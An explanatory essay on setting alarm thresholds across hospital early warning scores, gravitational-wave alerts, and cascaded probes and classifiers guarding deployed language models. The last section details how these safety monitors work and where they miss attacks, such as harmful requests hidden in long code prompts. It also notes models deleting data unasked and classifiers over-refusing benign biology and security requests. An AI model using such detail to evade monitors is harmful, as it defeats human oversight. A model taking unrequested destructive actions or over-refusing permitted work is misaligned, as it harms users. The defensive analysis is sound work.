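The study predates the change that made new confusion worth 3 points. That change probably increased the number of single-sign alarms, especially as the College tells staff to assume that confusion is new if they aren't sure. In Portsmouth, one in 26 observation sets had a single 3 and a total of 3 or 4, although the College describes a single 3 as "very unusual". At that rate, a large hospital gets dozens of these alarms a day.

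### Later studies

Nurses evidently do pay attention to single extreme signs. Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024), in *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2 in an acute respiratory unit*, studied 765 admissions to respiratory care in Nottingham in 2019. All of the patients had at least one recorded request for a review because of possible deterioration. The researchers counted which of 35,991 observation sets, taken in the evenings, at night and at weekends, led to an urgent medical review:

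| Total | Reviewed, no sign worth 3 | Reviewed, at least one sign worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 4.2% | 5.8% |

At totals of 3 or 4, patients with an extreme sign were about seven times as likely to get an urgent review. This supports the suspicion that staff in Portsmouth intervened more often for such patients. The percentages are small, but adverse events are also rare, so a few well-chosen reviews could prevent a sizeable share of them. But NEWS2 already recommended a review for any single sign that scored 3 in 2019, so the difference may partly reflect the rule.

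The single-sign trigger would have increased alarms by under 7% in Nottingham, compared with 40% in Portsmouth. In Nottingham, 594 sets had a total of 3 or 4 with an extreme sign, while 8,971 had a total of 5 or more. Oxygen treatment probably explains much of the difference between the hospitals, since 60% of the Nottingham sets came from patients on extra oxygen, for whom the trigger is redundant. The Portsmouth figure therefore may not apply to every ward.

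In Nottingham, 93.5% of the sets with a total of 5 or more had no urgent review. Some of this is sensible, because senior nurses could stand down an alarm if the patient already had a treatment plan. Also, a patient whose total stays at 6 all night produces several alarms but may need only one visit. Gonem and colleagues warn that filtering so many alarms imposes a mental burden on staff and could lead to alert fatigue, in which people start to overlook real warnings. They didn't measure whether this harmed patients.

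In Gonem and colleagues' treatment data, human judgement seems to catch cases that both triggers miss. Of the 687 urgent reviews, 101 were for patients with totals below 5, and only 23 of those patients had an extreme sign. Reviews at a total of exactly 5 changed the patient's treatment 38% of the time, less often than reviews at lower or higher totals. They suggest that a review at 5 often happens because the protocol requires it, while one at a lower total happens because a nurse is worried.

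A Belgian study by Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues (2025), *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)*, also favoured the total. They tested a score for frail older patients on 511 people with a median age of 85. They had planned to trigger the alarm at a total of 4 or a score of 3 on any single measurement, but they recommended a total of 5. This is only indirect evidence about NEWS, because GEWS gives 3 points more readily. For example, a temperature just above 38.0°C scores 3 in GEWS but 1 in NEWS.

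The Royal College of Physicians cites an analysis of almost 104,000 admissions that compared NEWS, a total score, with 44 sets of single-sign criteria. NEWS distinguished well between patients at higher and lower risk, while the single-sign criteria triggered often. In a second 2015 paper, *Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores*, Jarvis and colleagues simplified NEWS and 35 other scores by counting each sign only as normal or abnormal. The simplified NEWS performed better than every score except standard NEWS. This suggests that much of the information in a total comes from the number of abnormal signs, which a single-sign trigger doesn't count.

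*NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients in the emergency department* gives a partly different result. Among 1,586 patients already triaged to the two most urgent categories, the single-sign system was more strongly associated with death and with critical care in the department than any cut-off on the NEWS2 total, but a NEWS2 total above 4 was more strongly associated with admission to intensive care. All the rules predicted the outcomes poorly, with AUROCs below 0.7, and the estimate for death was imprecise. The study tested single signs as a replacement for the total, not as an addition to it.

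Even a correct alarm may not help the patient. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* notes that systematic reviews and randomised trials have found no clear clinical benefit from NEWS or other early warning scores. The single-sign trigger could therefore have prevented at most the extra 0.09 events a day in Portsmouth, if staff otherwise behaved the same way.

### What a lesser response changes

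A false-alarm budget that counts alarms treats them all as equally expensive. When different alarms lead to different responses, the operator should limit their total cost instead. If a false alarm from the total costs c₁ and one from a single sign costs c₂, and the system raises n₁ and n₂ of them a day, the limit is

c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ ≤ C

where C is the daily cost the operator will accept. If the lesser response costs a quarter as much, the operator can have four single-sign false alarms for the price of one from the total. In Portsmouth, the 87 extra escalations would then add about 10% to the cost of responding rather than 40%.

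The same reasoning limits how burdensome the lesser response can be. Let p be the chance that a patient is about to have an adverse event and b the benefit of responding if so. A response is worthwhile when p × b is greater than its burden. Suppose the full response is only just worthwhile at a total of 5. A total of 3 from one sign carries about a quarter of that risk, so a response with the same benefit could be no more than a quarter as burdensome. If the lesser response were only half as effective, it could be no more than an eighth as burdensome.

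Giving both kinds of false alarm the same weight also assumes that the same staff can handle either. In practice the critical-care team responds to totals of 7 or more, so single-sign alarms don't directly use up its time. They take up the time of ward doctors, who also respond to totals of 5 and 6.

The College cited the Portsmouth study when it ranked a score of 3 on a single measurement below a total score of 5, but this change may reduce the workload only modestly. The medical team still has to review the patient, and the College's summary still calls for an urgent review. The nurses' work doesn't fall, because they must repeat the measurements at least hourly until the review. Gonem and colleagues cite an estimate of five minutes for each set. If a patient on four-hourly observations waits four hours for a review, hourly measurements take the nurse an extra 15 minutes. Each extra set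 could also cause another false alarm.

Jarvis and colleagues suggest a less demanding response, in which one extreme sign leads to more frequent measurements but doesn't by itself bring a doctor. If the reading was a mistake or the problem passes, the next set of measurements will usually show it. If the patient is getting worse, other signs may start to change and raise the total score to 5. But this response delays the doctor for a patient with one failing organ whose other signs stay normal, and the trigger is meant to protect that patient.

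Their other suggestion would reduce that risk by giving each vital sign a more extreme limit that does trigger a call to a doctor, perhaps set where the patient's risk matches that of a total score of 5. Hospitals would need a lot of data to find those limits because such extreme readings are rare.

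## Gravitational-wave alerts from several search programs

Astronomers who look for gravitational waves also need thresholds that noise rarely reaches. Several programs search the same data, and the network that runs them allows each program only one false alarm every few months or years.

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space, produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. The LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA network records them with four detectors: two LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan. The network publishes an alert within minutes of finding a promising candidate. Astronomers can then point their telescopes at the source before any light from it fades, so a false alert wastes their observing time.

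In this field, each search program gives every candidate its own false-alarm rate, which is the number of noise events per year that the program would rank above that candidate. The rate is measured per unit of time rather than as a share of benign cases. *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes it as a p-value normalised by time. The network uses the any-alarm rule, sending an alert if at least one program gives the candidate a rate below the limit for the candidate's class.

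### From an overall limit to a limit for each program

There are two main classes of search. Merger searches look for pairs of black holes or neutron stars that spiral together, and most of them compare the data with a bank of predicted waveforms. Burst searches look for any short signal that appears in several detectors at once. The *Data Analysis* page of LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's public alert guide gives the limits for each class. The figures below date from the second of the three parts of the fourth observing run (O4). That part ended in January 2025.

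| Class | Overall limit on false alarms | Trials factor | Limit for each program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers | One a month | 6 | One in six months |
| Bursts | One a year | 3 | One in three years |

The network divides its overall false-alarm limit by a *trials factor* because several programs run at once. For mergers, the limit is one false alarm a month, or 12 a year, so each of six searches may produce 2 a year. This is an equal split under the union bound. The trials factor is six for mergers and three for bursts because five merger programs and two burst programs were running, and the network added one to each count for RAVEN, which looks for candidates that coincide with a gamma-ray burst or a supernova alert.

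The guide doesn't explain why the false-alarm budget for bursts is a twelfth of the budget for mergers, but the split is sensible. Every highly significant candidate so far is consistent with a merger, so a burst alarm is more likely to be false than a merger alarm.

A second tier has a much looser limit. Any candidate with a false-alarm rate below two a day, with no trials factor applied, automatically triggers a low-significance alert. According to the guide, up to ten of these false alarms a day are expected from merger searches and four from burst searches. Nobody at the network checks low-significance alerts, but people review every significant alert within 24 hours and confirm or retract it. The strict limit therefore reduces the number of false alarms that reviewers, as well as astronomers at their telescopes, have to deal with.

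Four other searches are designed to detect a merger up to a minute before it happens. Each is limited to one false alarm every four months, so together they can add one false alarm a month.

Each program's false-alarm limit changes when programs join or leave. *PyCBC Live Search for Compact Binary Mergers* (2026) gives the O4 limit as one per N months, where N depends on the number of active merger searches. According to LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Change Log* (2025), the merger factor became 4 in November 2023, and the network revised its factors again in April and August 2024. A candidate with a false-alarm rate of one in five months could therefore count as significant in one part of the run but not another. Two searches for objects lighter than the Sun, announced in February 2025, got their own trials factor. Adding them to the merger count would have tightened every merger program's limit to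 one in eight months.

Such changes are easy to get wrong. Near the start of O4, LIGO's *Correction(s) in "Alert Threshold Trials Factor" section on analysis page* recorded that the guide gave a trials factor of 6 for mergers while the alert software used 5.

*GWTC-3* (2021) gives the overall limits for the third run (O3) as one merger false alarm every two months and one burst false alarm a year. The merger budget for O4 was therefore twice as large. The network's latest catalogue, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), gives late October or mid-November 2026 as the planned start of the next run. The trials factors may change again then.

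### Making background by shifting time

To measure a rate of two a year, a program needs many years of noise. Nobody can shield a detector from gravitational waves, so no recording is certain to be free of signals either. Most programs solve both problems by using the distance between detectors. A real signal reaches the two LIGO sites within about 10 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel between them. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA's *Online Pipelines* describes how the program PyCBC Live uses this:

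1. Take a few hours of recent *triggers*, moments when one detector's data resemble a predicted waveform.
2. Shift one detector's triggers by 100 milliseconds, then by 200, and so on through every possible multiple.
3. Rank every pair of triggers that now coincides. These pairs must be accidental, because the shift is much longer than the travel time.
4. Count the accidental pairs that rank above the candidate, and divide by the total length of shifted data.

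Five hours of data allow about 180,000 shifts of up to five hours each, which add up to roughly 100 years of background. SPIIR, another merger program, shifts a week of data 100 times to get about two years. An event that noise produces once every six months would appear about 200 times in the first background and four times in the second.

The 100 years of background reuse the same five hours of triggers, so one loud *glitch*, a burst of noise from the instrument or its surroundings, can distort the whole estimate. Suppose one detector has a glitch and the other produces an ordinary trigger every second. Over all the shifts, the glitch coincides with about a fifth of the other detector's 18,000 triggers, making 3,600 accidental pairs, or about 35 for each year of background. If the program ranks these pairs by loudness alone, any quieter candidate gets a false-alarm rate of at least 35 a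 year and can't meet a limit of two a year until the glitch leaves the five-hour window. The merger programs therefore reject many glitches by also checking whether a loud trigger has the shape of a real signal.

Shifting one detector's data in time separates the two halves of a real signal, but each half stays in the background and can coincide with noise in the other detector. These mixed pairs usually rank below the signal itself, since only one half is loud, but they can hide a weaker signal a few hours later. Deleting suspected signals from the background would prevent this, but it would also delete noise that looks like a signal, making the next noise event of that kind seem more significant than it is.

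Few signals get into the background when detections are days apart, but in tests with simulated signals they can cause a noticeable bias, as Moustakidis, Moustakidis and colleagues point out in *The best of all worlds* (2026). The network added 50,000 simulated signals to a replay of 40 days of O3 data, and the programs detected 5,750 of them, about six an hour. The signals raised the programs' estimates of their own false-alarm rates, much as mislabelled attacks in a reference set raise a threshold.

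### Grouping candidates into one event

A strong merger usually triggers several search programs, and the network publishes one alert for all of them. LIGO/Virgo/KAGRA groups candidates within one second of each other into a *superevent*, which is meant to represent one source. The window grows as candidates join, so a superevent can last longer than a second. If there are ten unrelated noise candidates a day, a given one has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of falling within a second of another. So when two programs produce noise candidates at the same moment, the same glitch almost certainly triggered both.

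One candidate in the group supplies the sky position and other details for the alert. The network prefers, in order, a candidate that meets the alert limit, one from a merger search, one seen by more detectors, and one with a higher signal-to-noise ratio (how strongly the signal stands out from the noise). Baral, Messick and Brady (2025), in *A Neural Network Approach to Preferred Event Selection for Low-Latency Gravitational-Wave Alerts*, study whether the last criterion picks the most accurate sky position, which affects where astronomers point their telescopes but not whether an alert goes out.

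### How strict the trials factor is

Dividing a false-alarm budget equally among search programs is too strict if the programs raise false alarms on the same glitches. *Search for intermediate mass black hole binaries* (2019) combines three searches by Tippett's method, which assumes that their lists of candidates are independent, and calls the resulting trials factor of 3 conservative.

The merger programs seem to share few false alarms. *A Unified p_astro for Gravitational Waves* (2023) found so few noise triggers in common between programs that their distribution was hard to estimate. In Moustakidis and colleagues' test set of 1,000 noise candidates, none set off all four programs. Joint calibration would therefore recover little of the false-alarm budget.

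The trials factor also reduces sensitivity less than its size suggests. In purely Gaussian noise, the false-alarm rate falls roughly as exp(−ρ²/2), where ρ is the signal-to-noise ratio. Near ρ = 8, making the false-alarm limit six times stricter raises the threshold only to 8.22. Because ρ is inversely proportional to a source's distance, a program loses under 3% of its range and about 8% of the mergers it could detect. Glitches make the tail of real noise thicker, so the true loss is larger.

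The any-alarm rule is too strict in a different way, because it ignores agreement between programs. Suppose two programs each give a candidate a false-alarm rate of one in two months. Neither meets the limit of one in six months, so the candidate gets only a low-significance alert. But if just 1% of one program's false alarms at that level also set off the other, noise would produce such a pair once in about 17 years. Separate alarms had the same weakness with the reading (1.9, 1.9).

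### Alerts, retractions and events seen by one program

During O3, the network sent 79 public alerts. *GWTC-5.0* (2026), the catalogue's main paper, reports 1,820 candidates from the live merger searches in the second part of O4 (O4b), which ran from 10 April 2024 to 28 January 2025. Of these, 114 met the strict limit, about one every two and a half days, and the network later retracted nine. Three came from early-warning searches and had no matching candidate in the full searches. Each of the other six was significant in only one program.

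At one false alarm a month, the merger searches could have produced nearly ten in those 293 days, or fewer given the time the detectors were off. The six retractions are consistent with that limit, but they include only the false alarms that reviewers recognised. When the network later reanalysed the data with better calibration, 94 of the 114 candidates had a false-alarm rate below one a year and at least a 50% probability of being real. Eleven candidates were neither retracted nor confirmed by those criteria, and some of them may be noise.

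The live searches missed few strong signals. The later analysis found 23 probable mergers for which they had issued no alert of either kind, and only three of these had a false-alarm rate below one per year.

All six retracted candidates from the full searches were significant in only one program, so the network could have avoided them by requiring two programs to agree. But this would also have removed real events. The catalogue lists 104 O4b candidates for which at least one program's later analysis gave a false-alarm rate below one a year. Of the first 39 by date, seven were below that limit in only one program. Some of the seven are marginal, but GstLAL gave GW240716_034900 a false-alarm rate of less than one in 100,000 years, while PyCBC gave it 3.5 a year. Only MBTA found GW240526_093944, with a false-alarm rate of one in seven years.

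### Proposals for a single ranking

Astronomers have long looked for a way to rank candidates higher when several search programs find them, without requiring more than one program to do so. *Detecting transient gravitational waves in non-Gaussian noise with partially redundant analysis methods* (2012) proposed ranking candidates by the likelihood ratio of all the programs' outputs. The 2023 paper on a unified p_astro combines the outputs into one probability that a candidate is real, so no trials factor is needed.

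Moustakidis and colleagues trained five neural networks and averaged their scores. The input is 20 numbers, five from each of four merger programs, including the false-alarm rate, the signal-to-noise ratio and whether the program reported anything at all. They tested the ensemble on 1,000 simulated signals and 1,000 noise candidates from O3. With thresholds set so that each method detected 90% of the signals, the share of noise candidates flagged was:

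| Mass of the merging pair | Ensemble | At least one program below a common limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 19% |
| High | 5% | 46% |

These gains are large, but they were measured at false-alarm rates far above the network's budget. The full noise set had 9,951 candidates from O3, which lasted about a year, so one false alarm a month would be about 12 of them, or 0.12%. The ensemble's strictest published threshold flagged 3% of noise candidates in the test, or about 25 false alarms a month. A budget of 0.12% allows about one false alarm among the 1,000 test candidates, which is too few to measure performance reliably.

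The comparison with the network's own rule has a similar problem, because Moustakidis and colleagues included only noise candidates with false-alarm rates of one a month or more. The rule's false-alarm limit was one in five months, so it could hardly have flagged any of that noise. It flagged none and caught 40% of the simulated signals, while the ensemble caught 89% at its strict threshold.

The noise set also contained real signals. Of the 78 confident events in the O3 catalogue, 26 were labelled as noise because their false-alarm rates were so high during the live run. The ensemble still classified 13 of them as signals. But an operator who used this set to choose a threshold of one false alarm a month would let only 12 of its candidates cross, and many of those could be real signals.

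On O3's public alerts, the ensemble rejected 8 of 21 retracted events as noise and kept 89% of the real ones, while the network's limit rejected one and kept 95%. With roughly 60 real alerts, the ensemble would reject seven more false ones than the network's limit and lose three or four more real ones. The test put the network's limit at a disadvantage because these events had become public by passing a similar limit.

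Ashton, Malz and Colombo (2026), in *Enhancing Gravitational-Wave Detection*, fitted a logistic regression to the same replay and used conformal prediction to turn its output into a calibrated confidence. This confidence ranked signals above noise better than the lowest false-alarm rate from any program did, although the uncertainty ranges for the two overlapped. GstLAL gave one noise candidate a false-alarm rate of one in about 300 years, but the candidate's calibrated confidence was only 0.35.

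The same model, applied to O3, gave a confidence below 0.5 to GW190425, the second observed merger of two neutron stars. Only GstLAL had found it. LIGO's Hanford detector was offline at the time, so the other programs' failure to find the signal was weak evidence that it was noise. The model also raised the confidence in GW200311_103121, a possible neutron-star merger that three programs had found but none had ranked highly. Ashton and colleagues don't claim it as a detection.

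### Reasons to keep separate searches

These proposals would keep the programs and merge their outputs. The network runs several programs so that alerts continue when one fails, and because simulations show that two or more together can find more signals than any one alone. Separate limits also make it simple to change the set of programs. When SPIIR and MLy joined the live searches in 2024, the network only had to revise its trials factors, whereas a fitted ranking would have needed new training data. If a program went offline, a ranking that treats a missing report as evidence of noise could also rank real signals too low until someone corrected it.

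A merged ranking also needs its own background. Each program estimates its background separately, and some don't time-shift the data, so their backgrounds don't show how often the same noise would trigger two programs. The 2023 paper on a unified p_astro suggests that the programs may have to coordinate their time shifts. Coordinated shifts would make it possible to count how often noise reaches a given value of the merged ranking.

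With that background, the network could run the merged ranking as one more merger search, just as a fused score can have its own share of a false-alarm budget. Moustakidis and colleagues also present their ensemble as a complement to the existing programs. Adding this search would raise the trials factor from 6 to 7 and lower each program's limit from two false alarms a year to about 1.7. In Gaussian noise, each program would lose less than 1% of the mergers it can detect.

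## Probes and larger classifiers guarding deployed language models

The gravitational-wave network runs all of its search programs on the same data. Companies that serve language models usually can't afford to run their best detectors on every conversation, because checking each one with a second model of similar ability could double the cost. Several companies instead use a *cascade*, in which a detector that is cheap to run, often an activation probe, checks all the traffic, and a more expensive one checks only the conversations the first one flags.

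A first-stage alarm doesn't block anyone, so the operator can set a loose first threshold. A case with moderate evidence then gets a closer look, whereas a single strict threshold would let it pass.

### The limits of a two-stage check

Suppose the first stage flags 5% of benign exchanges (an exchange is a request and the model's answer), and the second stage also flags 2% of those. The system then blocks 5% × 2% = 0.1% of benign exchanges. The operator has to measure the 2% on benign exchanges that the first stage flagged, because these look more suspicious than most and are more likely to set off the second stage too.

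Detection rates multiply in the same way. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the second confirms 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A perfect second stage would raise this only to 95%, because it never receives the other 5%.

Suppose the earlier detector A is a first stage that needs little compute, and detector B is a second stage that needs much more. The 5% of benign cases that score highest on A go to B, and every rule in the table has a total false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

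| Rule | Benign cases that B scores | Attack raises both by 3 | Attack raises only A by 3 | Attack raises only B by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, B decides | 5% | 76% | 2% | 4% |
| Cascade, A + B decides | 5% | 85% | 18% | 4% |
| Cascade, A can also block alone | 5% | 78% | 39% | 4% |
| Sum, no cascade | 100% | 88% | 17% | 17% |
| Separate alarms, no cascade | 100% | 62% | 39% | 39% |

Under the third rule, A uses half of the false-alarm budget to block the most extreme cases itself, and B decides the rest of the referred cases.

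When an attack shifts both detectors' scores, a cascade that uses the summed score for referred cases catches almost as many attacks as summing the scores on every case, and it runs B a twentieth as often. When an attack shifts only B's score, every cascade catches about 4% of attacks, because A refers them to B no more often than it refers benign cases. When an attack shifts only A's score, the catch rate depends on whether the final decision still uses that score after referral. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have described systems that resemble the first, second and third rules, respectively.

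### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, and don't check its answers. According to the paper, the findings informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini.

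A prompt can contain a million tokens, and a probe has to reduce its readings on all of them to one score. The main designs do this in different ways:

- The *linear mean probe* scores every token and takes the plain average.
- The *attention probe* takes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight.
- *MultiMax* keeps only the highest token score. It does this for several learned scoring rules and adds the results.
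- The *rolling probe* takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest window.

The table compares them with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to judge whether a request was harmful. The long prompts are mostly ordinary code, and the long attacks hide a harmful request in it.

| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
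|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| Rolling | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The averages miss long attacks because a short harmful passage barely changes an average over a million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' average margin missed rare faults for the same reason. MultiMax catches almost all of the long attacks, but a long benign prompt gives it many more chances to find one suspicious token, so its false-alarm rate rises from 0.3% on short prompts to 7.8% on long ones. The rolling probe is a compromise, since a single odd token can't dominate a window as easily as it can set a maximum.

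Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. Its weighted error was 2.4%, slightly lower than the rolling probe's, but training it cost 22 times as much. An automated search through about 2,500 designs, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the probe's code, produced one with an error of 2.5%.

### Weights instead of a false-alarm budget

Kramár and colleagues did not fix a false-alarm budget. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with these weights:

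- 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts
- 5 for missed attacks
- 2 for false alarms on benign prompts about security, such as a question about a past data breach

One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The method keeps lowering the threshold as long as each extra point of false alarms raises the detection rate by more than ten points. This trade-off determines the false-alarm rate, which can differ from one probe to the next.

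The weights make a large difference. The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes missed too many. With the lower weight, the rolling probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on ordinary prompts but missed 17% of short attacks, about twice as many as with the higher weight.

The validation data contained only short prompts, so this procedure did not limit false alarms on long ones. That explains how MultiMax could have such a high false-alarm rate on long prompts. An operator with enough long benign prompts could avoid this by setting separate thresholds for short and long prompts.

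### Asking a language model about the middle band

In the Gemini cascade, the probe has two thresholds. The system allows prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. It sends the rest to a prompted language model, whose classification is final.

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model, so the cascade's cost depends almost entirely on how many prompts it refers. Kramár and colleagues report that referring about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean referring about 2% of prompts if those prompts are of average length.

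Sending more prompts to Flash than the best setting does made the results worse. This suggests that the probe is more reliable than Flash when the probe's score is very high or very low, so letting it decide those cases improves accuracy as well as saving money. However, the evidence for an improvement over Flash alone is weak, because the error bars for most settings overlap and the researchers chose the best setting using the test data.

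### Anthropic's combined score

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions, all of which guard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| System | Computation, relative to the first system | Live queries refused |
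|---|---|---|
| One classifier for requests, one for answers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a small and a larger classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The last version works in four steps:

1. A probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. It smooths its readings over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token is less likely to set it off.
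2. If the probe's score crosses a first threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores the exchange.
3. The system calculates 0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score, with both scores expressed as log-odds.
4. If this combined score crosses a second threshold, the system refuses.

The researchers ran this version in a shadow deployment throughout December 2025, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting users. The probe referred about 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, or about one in 110 of the referred exchanges. The false-alarm rate could be slightly lower than 0.05%, since some flagged exchanges may have been harmful.

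The probe's score keeps slightly more than half the weight after the referral, so the classifier's score can't easily outweigh it. If the probe's score rises by one point, the classifier's has to fall by 1.2 points to cancel the change. Adding the scores makes sense because both detectors look for the same harm, and most attacks should raise both scores. On recorded attacks, the probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. A nearly equal weighting did best, although Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights in that experiment using the same attacks on which they measured the result.

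The newer paper compares the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first version, which overstates the improvement. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured an increase of 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. In the newer paper's table, the previous generation refused 0.073% of queries, and both intermediate versions refused fewer than the probe version did.

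The clearest gain is in computation. In the cascade of two classifiers, the smaller one uses about a third as much compute as the larger and runs on all traffic, while the larger runs on about 10% of it. The total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. A probe uses almost no compute, so a cascade that starts with a probe and refers 5.5% of traffic needs about 0.055, or an eighth as much as the two-classifier cascade. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

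The probe version also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses found by paid testers, with one in about 198,000 attempts. The cascade of two classifiers had five in 569,000. At the cascade's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Sampling what the first stage passes

A second detector can catch attacks that the first stage misses only if it sees some of the traffic that the first stage passes. Suppose the operator also runs it on a random sample of that traffic and lets it block directly. If the first stage catches a share d of harmful exchanges and the sample covers a share r of the rest, the upper limit on detection rises from d to

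d + r(1 − d)

With d at 95% and r at 5%, the limit rises only to 95.25%.

The sample also uses part of the false-alarm budget. In the cascade where B decides, if the operator keeps 0.08% for referred cases and gives 0.02% to a 5% sample of the others, detection of attacks that raise only B's score rises from 4% to 7%, and B's workload almost doubles. Detection of attacks that raise both scores falls from 76% to 74%, because the threshold for B on referred cases must be higher.

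Direct alarms on a small sample therefore block few additional attacks, but the sample is a good check on the first-stage probe. Suppose 200 harmful exchanges a day get past the probe. A 5% sample would contain about ten of them, and the second detector might flag most of these. Without the sample, the operator would have no sign that the probe was missing anything. Sampling also works better against persistent misuse. If one account sends 50 harmful exchanges that the probe passes, there is a 92% chance that the sample includes at least one.

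### Budgets for blocking, review and computation

The two thresholds need separate false-alarm budgets because a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra computation, while one at the second stage denies a user an answer. At Anthropic's rates, a service that handled a million exchanges a day would run the second classifier on 55,000 of them and refuse 500. If staff spent five minutes reviewing each refusal, they would need about 42 hours a day. Reviewing every referral to the second classifier would take over 4,500 hours a day.

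The main limit on the first threshold is thus computation. Anthropic says its whole system adds about 1% to computation, and the second stage uses nearly all of that. Referring twice as much traffic to that stage would therefore add about another 1%. It would also raise the upper limit on detection, and the operator could keep refusals at 0.05% by making the final threshold slightly stricter.

OpenAI uses the any-alarm rule at the first stage, where false alarms do little harm. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), several fast classifiers check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If any of them flags it, a language model trained to apply safety rules decides whether to block the answer. Each additional classifier refers more conversations to that model, which takes more computation, but the operator doesn't have to split the false-alarm budget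 for blocked users among the classifiers.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also has activation classifiers that pause an answer while a separate check tests whether it is harmful. If the check finds nothing wrong, the answer continues, so a false alarm from the activation classifier only delays the answer.

Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds go through deeper automated review, and a person then reviews some of them. Staff time therefore depends on how many accounts cross those thresholds rather than on how many individual answers the system blocks. Hospital early warning scores similarly use different thresholds to trigger different responses.

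A separate monitor checks for actions by the model that the user didn't intend, such as deleting data without being asked. It runs while the model works and can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI calls the monitor's thresholds "conservative", which presumably means that the monitor intervenes readily.

### Thresholds for each kind of harm

A provider that guards against several kinds of harm can give each its own classifier, threshold and response. Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its 2026 models. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists classifiers for offensive cybersecurity, biology, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and some work on developing advanced language models. A blocked request can go to a less capable model, such as Opus 5 for biology or Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. This makes a false alarm less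 disruptive than a refusal would be, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms.

The page gives no false-alarm rates, but Anthropic says they are lowest in the biology, copying and model-development categories. For that reason, it charges for requests that these classifiers block before the model has answered. It doesn't charge for such blocks in other categories, and it tells users to expect frequent switches in cybersecurity.

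Anthropic describes its cybersecurity threshold in terms of a *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. It again chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's greater cyber capabilities, yet reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier can reduce false alarms even when the operator is more cautious, so users can't tell from the margin's width alone how often they will be blocked.

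Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost all biology requests, then rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In tests, this reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The figure covers correct switches as well as false alarms, and Anthropic doesn't give the rate before or after the change.

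OpenAI says it treats biology and cybersecurity as separate domains, tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, and applies different settings to vetted researchers. Its description of these monitors includes no numerical thresholds or false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic. Google DeepMind's researchers publish their weights and detailed error rates, but only for cybersecurity and only on test sets rather than live traffic.

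Rates for each category would be useful because false alarms affect some users more than others. Suppose 1% of a service's exchanges concern biology or chemistry, and all of its refusals occur in those exchanges. An overall refusal rate of 0.05% would then mean refusing 5% of them. Cunningham and colleagues note that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. In the Gemini tests, the rolling probe's false-alarm rate was 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 6.7% on short benign prompts about security. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 0.3% and 14.1%.
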